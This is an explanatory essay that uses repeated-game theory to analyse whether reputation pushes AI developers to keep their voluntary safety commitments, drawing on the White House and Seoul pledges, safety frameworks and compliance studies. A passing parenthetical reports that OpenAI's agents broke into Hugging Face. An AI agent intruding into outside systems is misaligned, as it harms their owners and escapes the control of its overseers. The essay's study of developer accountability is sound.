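# Reputational incentives for AI developers to keep voluntary safety commitments

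## What have AI developers promised, and what is a reputation?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that an AI developer makes when no law requires it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have made many of these commitments. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, and hold a model back if its safeguards fall short. Testing takes staff and time, and a company can lose customers if it releases a model late, so a developer will sometimes have a reason to break its word. The promises came with no penalty for breaking them, so whether a developer keeps them depends partly on what it loses when others see it break one. Game theorists use the theory of repeated games to work out when such a loss is large enough to matter.

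### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the signatories undertook to:

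1. test their models with internal and external "red teams", that is, people who deliberately try to make a model do harm, for instance by helping with a weapon or a cyberattack;
2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model) against theft from outside and inside;
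4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

It is much easier to tell when a company has broken some of these commitments than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to help with climate change. Wang and colleagues had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies against them.

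The commitments also covered fewer models than the headlines suggested. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it placed few obligations on a company some way behind the leaders. The September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which excluded smaller, cheaper versions of existing models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed to a more serious gap. The companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them. A company could arguably report alarming results, release the model anyway and still keep its commitments.

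The text of the commitments contains no penalty for breaking them, and the law firm Jones Day called them non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Wang and colleagues point out that no one created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies carried them out. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

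The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly tied the release of a model to the results of its tests. Sixteen organisations signed: all seven of the companies that had gone to the White House in July 2023, Cohere and IBM from the September group, and seven newcomers (xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that four more (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) followed in February 2025. The text is available as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each signatory agrees to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, check its models against them, and explain in advance what it will do if a model reaches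 them. In the extreme case, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

That clause covers development as well as release, so a company that cannot make a model safe would have to abandon a project on which it may already have spent a lot of money. But the developer sets the thresholds itself (with input from governments "as appropriate"), assesses its own model, and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. Signatories may also change their approaches if they announce the changes and give reasons. A developer that raises its threshold and explains why has therefore arguably kept its promise, although someone worried about the danger may think this little better than ignoring the threshold, which would break the promise. The Seoul text, too, contains no penalty for breaking it.

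### Frontier safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the general form in a 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are.

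Suppose that X is the ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Y might then require that determined users reliably fail to get such advice out of the released model, and that the developer store the weights where a terrorist group is highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even keep it. The primer lists as an advantage that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the rule, since those who think X is a long way off expect to do little beyond running the tests. But this also makes the promise easy to give, because the developer doesn't have to act on the rest of it until a model reaches the threshold, perhaps years later and in a market it did not foresee.

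METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain conditions for halting release and eight contain conditions for halting development. The wording varies more than these counts suggest:

- Microsoft undertakes to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.
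- Amazon undertakes only not to deploy.
- OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, undertakes to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same document gives its chief executive, or a delegate, the final decision and the power to accept remaining risk.
- xAI uses a number: before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions.
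- Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

An outsider with access to xAI's test could show a breach by counting, but would have to persuade others of what is acceptable to show one at Google DeepMind.

Not every signatory got as far as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had agreed to publish one and had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), though 01.AI and MiniMax had signed only days before the Paris deadline. And the frameworks that do exist keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, including the rewrite of February 2026 that removed its pledge to pause. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework in August 2026, after concluding that a coming model might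 have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the month before.)

Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they define their thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves, so each company still largely chooses what it promises.

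Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that voluntary commitments create "reputational stakes" that companies take seriously. He also complained that a company can withdraw from a commitment at any time with minimal immediate repercussions. Both claims may well be true of different companies at different times, and the theory of repeated games helps determine when each applies.

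### The repeated game

A driver pays a mechanic for a new brake part, and the mechanic either fits it or charges for it and leaves the old one in. Game theorists call a single encounter like this a stage game. Each player makes a choice, and what each gets depends on both choices. If the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, a mechanic who cares only about money leaves the old part in. A driver who understands this does not come in, and both miss a transaction that would have benefited them.

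Each model release is one stage game, in which the AI developer either carries out the tests and safeguards it promised or cuts them short. The other player is an audience, meaning any group whose trust benefits the developer: customers, investors, employees or governments. The audience decides how far to trust the developer and acts on that trust by buying, investing, taking a job or leaving the company unregulated.

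In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game many times and can look back at earlier rounds. The garage has new customers every week, and a large developer releases several models a year. A mechanic who skips a brake part today may therefore have no customers next month. The outcome depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, the money-minded mechanic will cheat in it because he has no later customers to lose. Drivers foresee this and stay away. But then behaving well in the second-to-last round earns him nothing, so he cheats in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It doesn't apply when the players don't know which round will be the last.

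The garage is a long-run player, which means it takes part in every round and cares about later ones. A tourist whose car breaks down is a short-run player, who cares only about the present round and responds to what he expects the garage to do, perhaps after reading what earlier customers wrote about it. The AI developer corresponds to the garage. A firm choosing a model for its next project is close to the tourist, and so is an engineer weighing two job offers. Treating governments as short-run players is more of a simplification, since they also deal with the same companies year after year.

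A long-run player's discount factor, usually written δ, measures how much it cares about the future. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now, and the same profit a round later is worth 81. A profit of 100 in every round, starting today, is worth 100/(1 − δ), which is 1,000 when δ = 0.9 but only 200 when δ = 0.5. A mechanic who plans to hand the business to his daughter has a higher discount factor than one who is about to retire. An AI developer may have a low discount factor because it is short of cash or because it doubts that it will still be in business when its next model is due.

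So far the driver has known that the mechanic cares only about money. Real drivers are unsure, because some mechanics would fit the part even if nobody could ever find out. Similarly, a committed type of AI developer keeps its promise however much it loses by doing so. An ordinary type keeps its promise only when it expects to lose more from getting caught breaking it than from the delay that keeping it would cause. The audience does not know which type it faces, and both behave alike when keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. They may also behave alike when it requires a large one, because an ordinary type can benefit from customers continuing to believe it is committed. A clean record is therefore rather weak evidence of character, but it may still be good evidence of what the developer will do next, as long as keeping the promise requires about as much sacrifice as before.

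A driver whose brakes fail a month after a repair cannot tell whether the mechanic cheated or the new part was faulty. Theorists call this imperfect monitoring, because the audience sees only a noisy signal of what the long-run player, here the mechanic, did. With AI developers, much of the signal comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A thin system card may mean that the developer hurried the tests, or that it tested thoroughly but its lawyers were cautious about what to publish.

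### What "reputation" means

People say a company has a good reputation if they like it, think it competent, or expect it to do what it said. A company can have one of these kinds of reputation without the others. Drivers may dislike a rude mechanic and still be certain that he installs the parts he charges for. If a developer skips promised tests to release a stronger model a month early, customers may think it more competent and its sales may rise, even as people trust its promises less. Rising sales after a broken commitment therefore do not prove that nobody noticed.

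In this theory, a reputation is only the expectation that a player will do what it said. A good reputation doesn't show that a developer behaves well, because a developer that promised almost nothing, and did only that, would have a perfect reputation. This gives any company that worries about its record a reason to promise less, or more vaguely.

Such a reputation can hold an ordinary type to an expensive promise only if three conditions are met. First, someone has to notice the breach, and the White House commitments began badly because nobody was assigned to look for breaches. Second, someone has to respond in a way that harms the developer. A week of angry commentary does not, if customers then renew their contracts and legislators turn to other business. Third, the developer has to care about later rounds, which a company close to bankruptcy may not. As a rough rule, the three factors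 multiply. If the audience notices only one breach in ten, its response has to do ten times as much harm to deter the developer as well as if it noticed every breach, and if customers, investors, employees and governments don't respond at all, noticing more breaches makes no difference.

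## When does a reputation make it worth keeping a costly promise?

An AI developer may break a promise even if everyone would notice and respond, because the saving is immediate and the response comes later. A small game with invented payoffs can show how much a developer must care about later rounds to keep its word.

### A single round

In each round, the developer either keeps its promise or cuts the safeguard and releases the model early. At the same time, the audience decides whether to trust it. A customer who trusts the developer might build a whole product on its model, while one who doesn't might use the model only for minor tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the audience's.

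| | Audience trusts | Audience does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its promise | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer cuts the safeguard | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses these numbers for a firm that chooses how hard to work and a customer who chooses between a customised and a standard product.

Being trusted adds 2 to the developer's payoff whether or not it keeps its promise, and keeping the promise subtracts 1. The audience does best by trusting a developer that keeps its promise and distrusting one that breaks it. If p is the probability that the developer keeps its promise, the audience's average payoff is 3p if it trusts the developer and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it doesn't. Trusting is therefore at least as good as distrusting when p is 50% or more.

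If the two sides play only once, the developer cuts, because cutting earns it 1 more whether or not the audience trusts it. The audience can work this out, so it doesn't trust the developer, and each side gets 1 when they could have had 2 and 3. A promise beforehand doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

### Many rounds

Now suppose the developer faces an audience over many releases, and no one knows which will be the last. The audience trusts the developer until it sees a breach, then never trusts it again, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. A developer that always keeps its promise earns 2 per release. One that breaks it earns 3 in that release, but afterward it can do no better than to keep breaking it and earn 1 per release. The developer therefore gains 1 once from a breach and loses 1 in every later release.

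With a discount factor of δ, a loss of 1 in every round from the next one onward is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … today, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The developer therefore keeps its promise when

(δ / (1 − δ)) × loss per round ≥ one-off gain.

Here the loss per round and the gain are both 1, so the condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. In general, δ has to be at least gain/(gain + loss per round). At δ = 0.9, the developer keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaking it is no more than nine times the loss per round. If the loss per round is 1, such a developer could keep a dozen promises that it would gain 1 or 2 by breaking, then break one for a gain of 10, without having changed.

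Real audiences may eventually trust a developer again after it breaks a promise. If the audience stays away for only one round, the developer loses δ, which is less than the 1 it gained, so it does better by cutting, however patient it is. If the audience stays away for two rounds, the developer keeps its promise when δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of about 0.62. For three rounds the figure is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that permanent distrust requires. When the gain from cutting is larger, the distrust must last longer. If the gain is 5, five rounds of distrust are not enough to deter cutting, however patient the developer is.

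### What does a company lose when customers leave?

A company that makes little profit from its customers loses little if they all leave. Klein and Leffler (1981) based their account of honest business on this point in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise about quality and that managers placed no value on honesty. Under these conditions, they found that firms in a perfectly competitive market always cheat, even though the model also assumes that every customer would hear of a breach by the next period.

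Fitting a real brake part costs the mechanic 90, including a normal wage for his time, and leaving the old one in costs him 40. If competition pushes the price down to 90, honest work earns him no more than he could earn elsewhere. Cheating earns him 50, and he loses nothing by changing jobs when his customers leave, so he cheats at any discount factor δ below 1. If the price is 100, each honest job earns him 10 above his costs, and he stays honest if (δ / (1 − δ)) × 10 is at least 50, which means δ must be at least 0.83. At a price of 140, he stays honest if δ is at least 0.5.

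Klein and Leffler call the extra 10 or 50 a price premium, and compare it to "protection money" that customers pay to make the firm keep its promises. Customers can also use the premium to decide which offers to refuse. If the mechanic's δ is 0.9, he stays honest at any price above about 95.60, so if he offers a driver genuine parts for 92, the driver should assume that they aren't genuine.

A premium like this attracts new firms. They can't win customers by charging less, since customers would take the lower price as a sign of cheating. Instead, they spend money on things that would lose their value if the firm cheated, such as an advertising campaign or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending works as collateral, unlike spending on an asset the firm could easily sell or rent out to get its money back after its customers had gone. By this reasoning, a data centre is rather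 poor collateral for an AI developer's promises, because the developer could rent it to a competitor.

On this argument, a price war between AI developers reduces what each would lose by breaking a promise, even if none of them becomes less patient. A developer that sells access to its models at cost has no premium to lose this year, but it may still have a lot to lose later. Klein and Leffler note that if customers expect a firm's sales to grow, a smaller premium today can be enough to make it keep its promises, and many investors in AI developers are presumably paying for such growth.

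They also observe that cheating is less of a problem when customers buy often. Suppose that an AI developer's δ is 0.9 per year. If customers can leave after one year, the developer will keep a safeguard as long as cutting it would save no more than nine times the annual loss from their leaving. If their contracts run for three years, and cutting the safeguard saves money in each of those years, the developer will keep it only if the annual saving is no more than about 2.7 times that loss. Long contracts, which suppliers like for other reasons, therefore make their promises less believable.

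### Learning from promises kept

Meeting the condition for keeping means that trust can last, but not that it will arise. If the audience expects the developer to cut in every round regardless of its past behaviour, the developer may as well cut, which proves the audience right. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. According to Mailath and Samuelson, a sufficiently patient firm in this game may end up with any average payoff from 1 to 2. They add that a long record of good behaviour gives customers no reason to expect it to continue, since the game after a hundred honest rounds is identical to the game at the start.

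People learn from records, and the theory can account for this if the audience is unsure which type of developer it faces. Suppose the audience initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is the committed type, and assume for easy arithmetic that an ordinary developer keeps a costly promise half the time. Out of 100 developers, 10 would be committed and 90 ordinary. After one costly promise, all 10 committed developers and 45 of the ordinary ones have kept their word, so a developer with a clean record is committed with probability 10/55, or 18%. Each further promise halves the number of ordinary developers with a clean record.

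| Costly promises kept so far | Committed developers left | Ordinary developers left | Belief that the developer is committed | Chance that it keeps the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 22.5 | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 10 | 11.25 | 47% | 74% |
| 4 | 10 | 5.6 | 64% | 82% |

An audience learns more from a kept promise when breaking it was more tempting. Suppose 10 of 100 developers always keep their promises, and the other 90 are ordinary developers who sometimes break them. If ordinary developers would keep a particular promise nine times out of ten, seeing a developer keep it raises the audience's belief that the developer is one of the 10 from 10% to only 11%. If they would keep it one time in ten, the belief rises to 53%. If keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, all 100 developers keep it and the belief stays at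 10%. For example, a developer whose models have never come near the thresholds in its frontier safety framework has kept its promise to halt, but so would any other developer in its position. Outsiders often can't tell how tempting it was to break a promise. When a company says that it delayed a model for safety reasons, they would need to know whether the model was otherwise ready.

A committed developer never breaks a promise, so one observed breach reduces the audience's belief that the developer is committed to zero, however long its record. (The belief falls less steeply when signals are noisy.) The audience now knows that the developer is ordinary, but may still trust it. If the audience expects ordinary developers to keep half their costly promises from now on, it is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. It is certain to withdraw its trust only if it expects the developer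 to keep fewer than half.

### Imitating the committed type

When the audience is unsure whether a developer is committed, an ordinary developer can profit by behaving like a committed one. The idea goes back to a puzzle about chain stores. A chain has shops in, say, twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. In the version in *Reputations*, a series of lecture slides (Samuelson 2012), the chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it lets the competitor in peacefully, and −1 where it starts a price war. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it won't fight there. By the same backward reasoning as in the mechanic example, it won't fight in any earlier town either, even though it seems obvious that it should fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

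Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small amount of uncertainty about the chain's payoffs. If competitors think there is even a slight chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by fighting as if it did. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise concluded that fighting early competitors may be rational even though each fight, taken alone, loses money. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of his MIT game theory course, explains that competitors then stay out until the last few towns, and that the number of these towns is the same whether the chain has a hundred shops or a thousand. A reputation can therefore deter competitors even when everyone knows which round is the last, though it still fails near the end.

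The chain store wants a reputation for hurting people, and the same mathematics would apply to an AI developer that wanted legislators to believe it would leave any state that regulated it. It also applies to keeping promises. In the equilibrium of permanent distrust described earlier, the audience expects every ordinary developer to cut. It believes there is a 10% chance that the developer is the committed type, and therefore a 10% chance that the promise will be kept, so it does not trust the developer. If an ordinary developer keeps the promise anyway, the audience becomes certain that the developer is committed, because it expected only committed developers to do this, and it trusts the developer in the next round. The developer earns 0 instead of 1 in the current round, which any reasonably patient developer would accept in return for that trust. The audience was therefore wrong to expect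 every ordinary developer to cut, and permanent distrust is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, generalised this argument by asking what a long-run player could be sure of earning if it always imitated the committed type. This approach avoids having to work out how anyone behaves in equilibrium. Deriving the answer for the trust game takes three steps.

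1. The audience withholds trust only in rounds when it thinks the developer has at most a 50% chance of keeping its promise.
2. If the developer keeps its promise in such a round, the belief in the committed type at least doubles. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is the old one divided by the probability that the audience had given to what it then saw, and dividing by a half or less means at least doubling.
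3. Starting from 10%, the belief can go to 20%, 40% and 80%, but a fourth doubling would take it past 100%. The audience can therefore wrongly distrust the developer at most three times.

The belief never falls in rounds when the audience trusts the developer, so the three bad rounds may be spread out. The developer does worst if they all come first. It then earns 0 three times and 2 in every later round, a discounted average of 2 × δ³ per round. At δ = 0.95 that is about 1.71, compared with the 2 it would earn if everyone knew from the start that it would keep its word. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general limit on the number of bad rounds as the logarithm of the initial belief divided by the logarithm of the threshold, which here is ln 0.1/ln 0.5, or about 3.3.

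The starting belief matters less than one might expect, and patience matters more:

| Initial belief in the committed type | Bad rounds at most | Secured at δ = 0.8 | Secured at δ = 0.95 | Secured at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.02 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.52 | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.83 |

A developer can always get a payoff of 1 by cutting in every round, so any figure below 1 is no use to it. Samuelson points out that patience helps here by making the bad rounds at the beginning easier to bear, whereas under the grim trigger it made the loss of trust a stronger deterrent.

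These guarantees are about the developer's profits. Because it could earn at least 1.71 by always keeping its promise, it must earn at least that in any equilibrium, but it may do so by behaving in some other way. Wolitzky gives the same caution about the general theorem. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that does better by being less reliable. In this game, an audience that knows the developer keeps its promises two times out of three still trusts it, and the developer then averages 2⅓ per round instead of 2. The most profitable reputation is for keeping just over half its promises, which is barely enough to be trusted and would earn the developer nearly 2.5.

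### Where AI developers may not fit

The audience in the game trusts the developer if it thinks the promise is at least 50% likely to be kept. That is reasonable for a customer who risks a disappointing product, but a government deciding whether to leave dangerous models unregulated would surely want better odds. Suppose the audience's payoff from trusting a developer that cuts its safeguards is −8, instead of the 0 in the table. The audience then trusts only if it thinks the promise is at least 90% likely to be kept. Each bad round now raises the belief by as little as a ninth, so the developer may have to sit through 21 of them, and at δ = 0.95 imitation guarantees it only 0.68. The guarantee from reputation is therefore weakest when misplaced trust would do the most harm. The company may also not survive for 21 rounds, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that Fudenberg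 and Levine's result relies on a long-run player who is very likely to have many rounds ahead.

Imitating a committed developer is also pointless unless the audience thinks one might exist. Samuelson reports the criticism that the result depends on conveniently assuming the right committed type is present. It isn't clear how likely a well-informed customer should think it is that an AI company would hold back its best model no matter how much it lost by doing so. That probability probably fell when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026. A less extreme type might be enough. If the audience thinks some developers accept delays of up to a few months, an ordinary developer can imitate them, and if it is patient, it can do about as well as if everyone knew it to be one of them. But it would then have a reputation only for accepting delays of a few months, which wouldn't help when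 a model needs to be delayed for a year.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply the theory to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They expect that a company will see the value of developing AI responsibly if it takes a long enough view of its dealings with customers and regulators. But they doubt that customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is, and they note that safety failures also harm people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian.

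The second problem is that customers may not care whether a developer keeps a safeguard, even if they know everything. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with biological weapons does little for an accountancy firm that uses the model to read invoices, so the firm might get 3 from relying on the model with or without it. The firm would then keep relying on the model, and the developer would cut the safeguard and earn 3 in every round. The reputational penalty has to come from an audience that cares about the safeguard, or from customers who take a broken safety promise as a sign that the developer will break other promises too. Askell and colleagues regard a company that cares only about profit as a worst case, since the people who run and work at AI companies also care about what their products do to others.

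A government raises a different difficulty, because it will still be there in later rounds. Suppose a developer tests its models carefully year after year while a legislature has a bill pending. The legislature can become quite sure that the developer will keep testing as long as the bill is pending, but it learns nothing about what the developer would do if the bill were dropped. Unlike a short-run player, the legislature will have to deal with the developer's later behaviour, so it might sensibly keep the bill pending however good the developer's record becomes. Wolitzky, and Mailath and Samuelson, both explain that Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee fails against long-run audiences for this reason, and that theorists have recovered it only under extra conditions.

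An audience that stops dealing with a developer may learn nothing more about it. In the trust game, the audience sees what the developer did even in rounds when the audience did not trust it. Mailath and Samuelson contrast this with a game in which the customer chooses whether to buy, and a firm without customers cannot show how it would have treated them. Distrust can then last forever, even if the firm would have behaved well. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI developer is in this position because he never finds out how its safety team works, whereas a customer who stays away can still read the system card.

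Finally, the table fixes in advance what counts as keeping the promise and what counts as cutting, but an AI developer writes its own promise and can amend it when it becomes costly to keep. Suppose a developer has kept three costly promises, so the belief is 47%, and it announces that it is raising a threshold that its new model would have crossed. The developer gains nothing from the announcement if the audience treats it as a breach, but if the audience treats it as keeping the promise, the developer earns 3 and can do the same again next time.

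The audience may reasonably be unsure how to interpret the amendment, because a committed developer could also discover that its old threshold was in the wrong place. If the audience thinks an ordinary developer is four times as likely as a committed one to make such an amendment, its belief that the developer is committed falls from 47% to 18%, where it stood after the first costly promise. An audience that had expected the amendment all along would not lower its opinion at all, because it had already withheld its trust. Klein and Leffler define a contract by the outcome that buyers anticipate, not by what the seller said, so in their terms such a developer has not broken a contract.

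## What can outsiders see of whether a promise is kept?

In the trust game, the audience learns after each release whether the developer kept its promise. In reality, outsiders can check only some promises. Anyone can see whether a company has published a system card, but a customer can't see how many chips the company gives its safety researchers.

Breaking a promise is more attractive when the breach takes longer to discover. Suppose the audience learns of a breach only after k releases. Until then, it still trusts the developer, so a developer that breaks its promise earns 3 per release instead of 2. Afterward, the developer earns 1 instead of 2. The extra profit is worth (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) today and the later loss is worth δᵏ/(1 − δ), so the developer keeps its promise when δᵏ is at least 0.5. This means δ must be at least 0.5 if the audience finds out after one release (as before), 0.84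 if it finds out after four, and 0.93 if it finds out after ten. If the audience never finds out, the developer cuts the safeguard however patient it is.

### What an outsider can check

The table lists some common promises, starting with the easiest to check.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What only insiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or a system card | Whether it exists and when it appeared | Very little |
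| Report a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests | What the document says about each | What the company left out |
| Test hard for dangerous abilities | The methods that the company describes | How hard the testers tried |
| Protect model weights from theft | General descriptions of the security | Whether the defences work |
| Test a model before staff use it widely | Usually nothing | When staff began using it |
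| Give computing power to safety research | The papers that come out of it | How many chips the researchers got |

Outsiders need no expertise to check whether a document exists. METR could name six Seoul signatories that lacked a frontier safety framework because the frameworks are either public or absent. When a company rewrites its framework, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see whether a threshold has changed.

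Outsiders have trouble judging what a developer's document says, and even more trouble noticing what it omits. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had released the same version of the model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind answered that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but someone who read only the summary would naturally have assumed that the company had tested exactly what it released.

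The result of a safety test depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, and a system card gives only a rough idea of that. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse to explain how to grow a virus even though it could. A tester who mistakes the refusal for inability will report that the model is safe. Another tester might use a version without the refusals, spend a month improving the prompts, and reach the opposite conclusion. Both can truthfully write that they tested for biological risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind record testing versions of their models without refusals, but its reviewers also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

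A company can be transparent to one audience and opaque to another. An engineer on a safety team knows roughly how many chips the team has, but an engineer considering a job offer there doesn't. Governments can negotiate access that customers will never get. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would let a few more people see what the bottom rows of the table describe.

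### The missing chips and the late model card

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the computing power needed to train and study models. Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining staff.

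*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. They said the team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike had just written publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%.

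An outsider could hardly have discovered this alone. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and from outside the paper looked like a sign that the pledge was going well. The people who knew better had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or for shares they had already earned, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the agreements.)

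Even insiders were unsure how much the company had promised. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet fallen behind when it closed the team.

Outsiders could tell from public dates that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after the model. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the card 22 days later, on 16 April. People could still dispute whether Google had promised a card by the earlier date, because it called the first version experimental.

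Google presumably saved very little by publishing a model card three weeks late, whereas a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have been very useful to the teams building its products. A developer that wanted to save money on safety at the least risk to its reputation would publish every card on time and use fewer chips for safety work.

The press reported the shortfall after ten months, which covered three or four of OpenAI's quarterly budgets. In the trust game, a delay of four rounds requires a δ of 0.84 per quarter, or about 0.5 per year. Most companies that expect to survive care more about next year than that, so such a delay might not tempt them to break a promise. It is more worrying that the shortfall might have stayed secret for the full four years if Sutskever and Leike had not left.

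### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the White House commitments, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. For each of 30 indicators, such as having a programme to detect threats from its own staff, a company got 1 point if the researchers found a document showing that it met the indicator, and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is quite a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

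The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but timing doesn't explain all the differences between companies. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

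A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a company's weights unprotected. The signatories had promised to publish reports only under the sixth commitment, which covered reports on new models, so a company could keep its security promise and still score zero. It might also have good reason to say little, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Some of the companies develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect.

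The scores measure disclosure, and they can make a company look worse or better than its conduct. Salesforce pays outsiders who report security flaws, but it got no point because it did not say that the programme covers its AI systems. If the programme already covered them, Salesforce could have gained the point by adding a sentence to its website. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The average for the commitment on recognising AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

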